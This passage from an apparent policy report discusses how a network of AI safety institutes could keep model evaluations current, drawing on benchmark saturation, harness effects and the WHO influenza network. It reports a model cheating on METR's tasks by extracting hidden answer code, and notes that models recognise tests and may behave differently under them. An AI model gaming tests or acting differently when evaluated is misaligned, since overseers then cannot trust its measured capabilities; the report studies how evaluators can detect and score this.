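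Other evidence suggests faster change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also doesn't justify halving the four-month doubling time, since recent horizons may already reflect some of the acceleration.

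### Tests that stop working

A test is saturated when strong models all score so close to the top that it can no longer distinguish between them. GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark in the Network's 2024 pilot, was already nearly saturated, because the American institute's score was only 3.6 points below the maximum.

A saturated test can also make institutes appear to have converged. Suppose one institute gets a model to score 50% and another, with poorer prompts, gets 30%. Two years later they give the same test to a much stronger model and get 99% and 97%. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 2, although neither institute has changed its methods. Anyone checking whether a network has brought its members closer together therefore has to use tests that are still difficult.

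New tests can also be too hard. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of professional tasks on which the best model scored 12%. Every model scored zero on law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), so that part of the test could not show which model was better. The developers plan to update the benchmark every three to six months.

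Test settings go out of date even when the questions are still useful. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a model learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles. The best model scored below 1% in March 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, but an institute that used only that harness to find out what Astra could do would have underestimated its achievable score by more than a third.

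Newer models also find more ways to cheat. When METR tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) reported that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

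Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 are honest successes, 20 are successes by cheating and 40 are failures. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 50% if the tester discards those attempts. The Network's July guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), recommends ways to prevent and detect cheating but gives no rule for scoring it. Two institutes could therefore follow the guidance and report success rates 20 percentage points apart from identical logs.

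Some models also recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Members of the Network recommend that evaluators report any case where a model mentions this. They add that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is still an open problem. A rule that relied on searching transcripts for "test" would stop working once models no longer used the word.

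### What can stay the same

Some evaluation practices stay useful as models change. A requirement to report the model version, the number of attempts and the uncertainty applies to any model, and the formula for the standard error of a success rate stays the same. Evaluators will still need separate sets of questions for tuning and for the final score, and will still need to compare a judge model's marks with human ones. Most of the reporting practices that ISED recommends on behalf of Canada's institute should last in the same way.

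Particular benchmarks, token limits, harnesses and judge models are likely to need replacing. Other advice may hold for some models but not others. Five attempts per puzzle were enough for the two models in the agent exercise, but a model that behaves less consistently might need twenty.

METR has used the same definition of the time horizon since March 2025, but it introduced a larger set of test tasks in January 2026 and longer ones in November. Both updates came within 20 months, the time the Network needed for its first guidance, though METR did not need nine other institutes to agree.

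Replacing tasks makes results harder to compare over time, because a jump may come from the new tasks rather than from better models. An institute can check this by running the old and new tests on the same models. If a model scores 90% on the old test and 40% on the new one, a later score of 60% on the new test is an improvement, even though it is lower than 90%. METR still shows its first series, which ends in November 2025, alongside the second.

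### How the influenza network keeps up

The World Health Organization (WHO) has coordinated a network of influenza laboratories since 1952. Influenza viruses mutate, so a vaccine that matched last year's viruses may protect poorly against this year's. The network deals with this on a fixed calendar:

1. Clinics take swabs from patients, and national influenza centres in more than 120 countries test them.
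2. The national centres send a selection of viruses to collaborating centres in Atlanta, Beijing, London, Melbourne and Tokyo.
3. Those centres compare the viruses' genes and check whether antibodies against the current vaccine strains still recognise them.
4. Experts meet in February to recommend strains for the northern hemisphere's next winter, and in September for the southern hemisphere's.
5. National regulators decide whether to follow the recommendation, and manufacturers then need about six months to produce the vaccine.

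The recommendation isn't binding, but countries have good reasons to take part. Next winter's virus may now be spreading on another continent, where a country's own clinics can't detect it. Sending a few samples costs little, and in return the country gets expert analysis, laboratory materials and a better chance of a vaccine that works.

This exchange broke down when one member thought it was unfair. Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu in 2007 because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. In 2011, WHO's members agreed that manufacturers that use the network would help pay for it, and that those that receive potentially pandemic viruses would promise vaccines or other benefits in return. Institutes that never see other institutes' findings on a frontier model might also stop contributing.

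Regular reviews don't guarantee a good match between the vaccine and the circulating virus. In February 2014 the experts chose a vaccine strain for the northern winter, but a different variant then spread. Vaccination reduced medical visits for influenza in the United States by only about 19% that season. But at their next scheduled meeting, in September, the experts switched to the new variant for the southern hemisphere.

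The calendar is also somewhat flexible. In February 2019 the experts postponed their choice of one strain by a month to collect more data. They have been slower to remove strains. Laboratories have not confirmed a natural case of one influenza lineage, B/Yamagata, since March 2020, but the experts did not advise leaving it out of vaccines until September 2023.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

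Any country with patients and a laboratory can collect its own samples of seasonal influenza, because nobody owns the virus. A frontier AI model belongs to a company that can refuse access to it, and the company's host government can tell it to refuse. Politics also affects the influenza network, as when the United States left the WHO in January 2026, but a clinic in Nairobi can still collect samples whatever the United States decides.

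Influenza experts also find out each winter whether they chose the right vaccine strains, because doctors can compare vaccinated and unvaccinated patients. AI evaluators can rarely check their judgments this way. If a model fails a safety test because it helps with biological weapons, and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, the test may have been too strict, or nobody may have tried.

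The Network would have to keep some of its replacement tests out of training data, because AI models can learn from published tests. The influenza network can safely publish its choice of strains because, although a virus evolves to escape immunity, publishing the WHO's recommendations doesn't affect how it evolves.

The most transferable part of the WHO procedure is its division between a stable method and a replaceable component. Manufacturers change the strain but keep most of the production process. AI institutes could similarly keep their reporting rules and replace only the list of tests. They could also exchange an equivalent of virus samples, such as transcripts in which a model cheated on a test or recognised one. These would show other members which tests had stopped working, without anyone having to hand over a model.

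### Choosing when to revise

The Network's members advise evaluators to number every version of a test, but their own document has no version number or date for its next review. When AISI announced the planned work on agents, it did not say when members would revisit this first document.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Broad principles | They last for years | Institutes can follow them and still get very different results |
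| Detailed protocols with version numbers | Readers know exactly which method produced a score | They go out of date quickly |
| Fixed review dates | Members can plan staff and money | A major change may come just after a review |
| Reviews triggered by a test result | Members respond when a method stops working | Someone has to run the test, report it and interpret it correctly |

Version numbers help only if they show what has changed. In NAAIMES's example scheme, correcting the wrong file name in the agent exercise would change the last digit, from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1. Adding puzzles would change the middle digit. Allowing ten attempts instead of one would change the design and create version 2.0.0, so readers would know not to compare its scores directly with earlier ones.

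When reviews happen on fixed dates, the time spent drafting matters as much as the interval between reviews. Suppose members review a protocol once a year and take seven months to agree on each revision. Just before a new version appears, evaluators are using a text based on evidence that is 19 months old. If members reviewed the protocol every six months and agreed on revisions in two, that evidence would be only eight months old. If horizons double every four months, they grow 27-fold in 19 months but only fourfold in eight.

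A trigger can shorten the wait, but only if members define it carefully. Suppose members agree to replace a test once any model scores 90% or more on it. The final set has 25 questions, and five models each have a true success rate of 80%. Each model has about a 10% chance of getting at least 23 right by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one of them sets off a needless review is

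1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

With 200 questions, the risk would be close to zero. Members could also require a second institute to confirm the score before starting a review.

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* discusses retesting a model after major updates, the addition of new tools such as web search, or outside discoveries that let users get more from it. It also describes three tiers of testing, starting with automated tests that take a few days to run. A worrying or surprising result leads to one or two weeks of closer work, then to several weeks of expert testing if necessary. The Network could apply the same idea to its methods by running a quick check of each protocol on every major model and doing a full review only when the check finds a problem.

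New tests have to be ready before a model arrives. METR (2026) reported that it had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's API before the model's release and used five tasks. Ten governments could hardly negotiate a new test in that time, though it is long enough to run one that is already prepared.

The designs work best together. Members could agree by consensus on a short set of principles and reporting rules, and review it every few years. A small technical group could maintain a numbered list of tests and settings, review it every six months, and replace an item sooner if a confirmed result showed it no longer worked. The ten members would give up their veto over each item on the list, though any institute could still use a different test if it explained why. Regular replacement would also make careless testing easier to notice, because weak elicitation is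 hard to see on a saturated test. In the earlier game of costly checks, an agreement is easier to sustain when detection is faster.

Someone would have to do this work between meetings. *Safer together*, which draws on a 2024 report by the non-profit The Future Society, compares three kinds of secretariat. A rotating secretariat shares influence among members but can lose knowledge at each handover. A permanent office in one country is more stable but may favour its host. An international organisation could bring in more countries but respond more slowly. For a list that changes twice a year, losing test logs or waiting six months for approval would be a serious problem. That favours a permanent technical team, even if the Network keeps rotating the role of coordinator.
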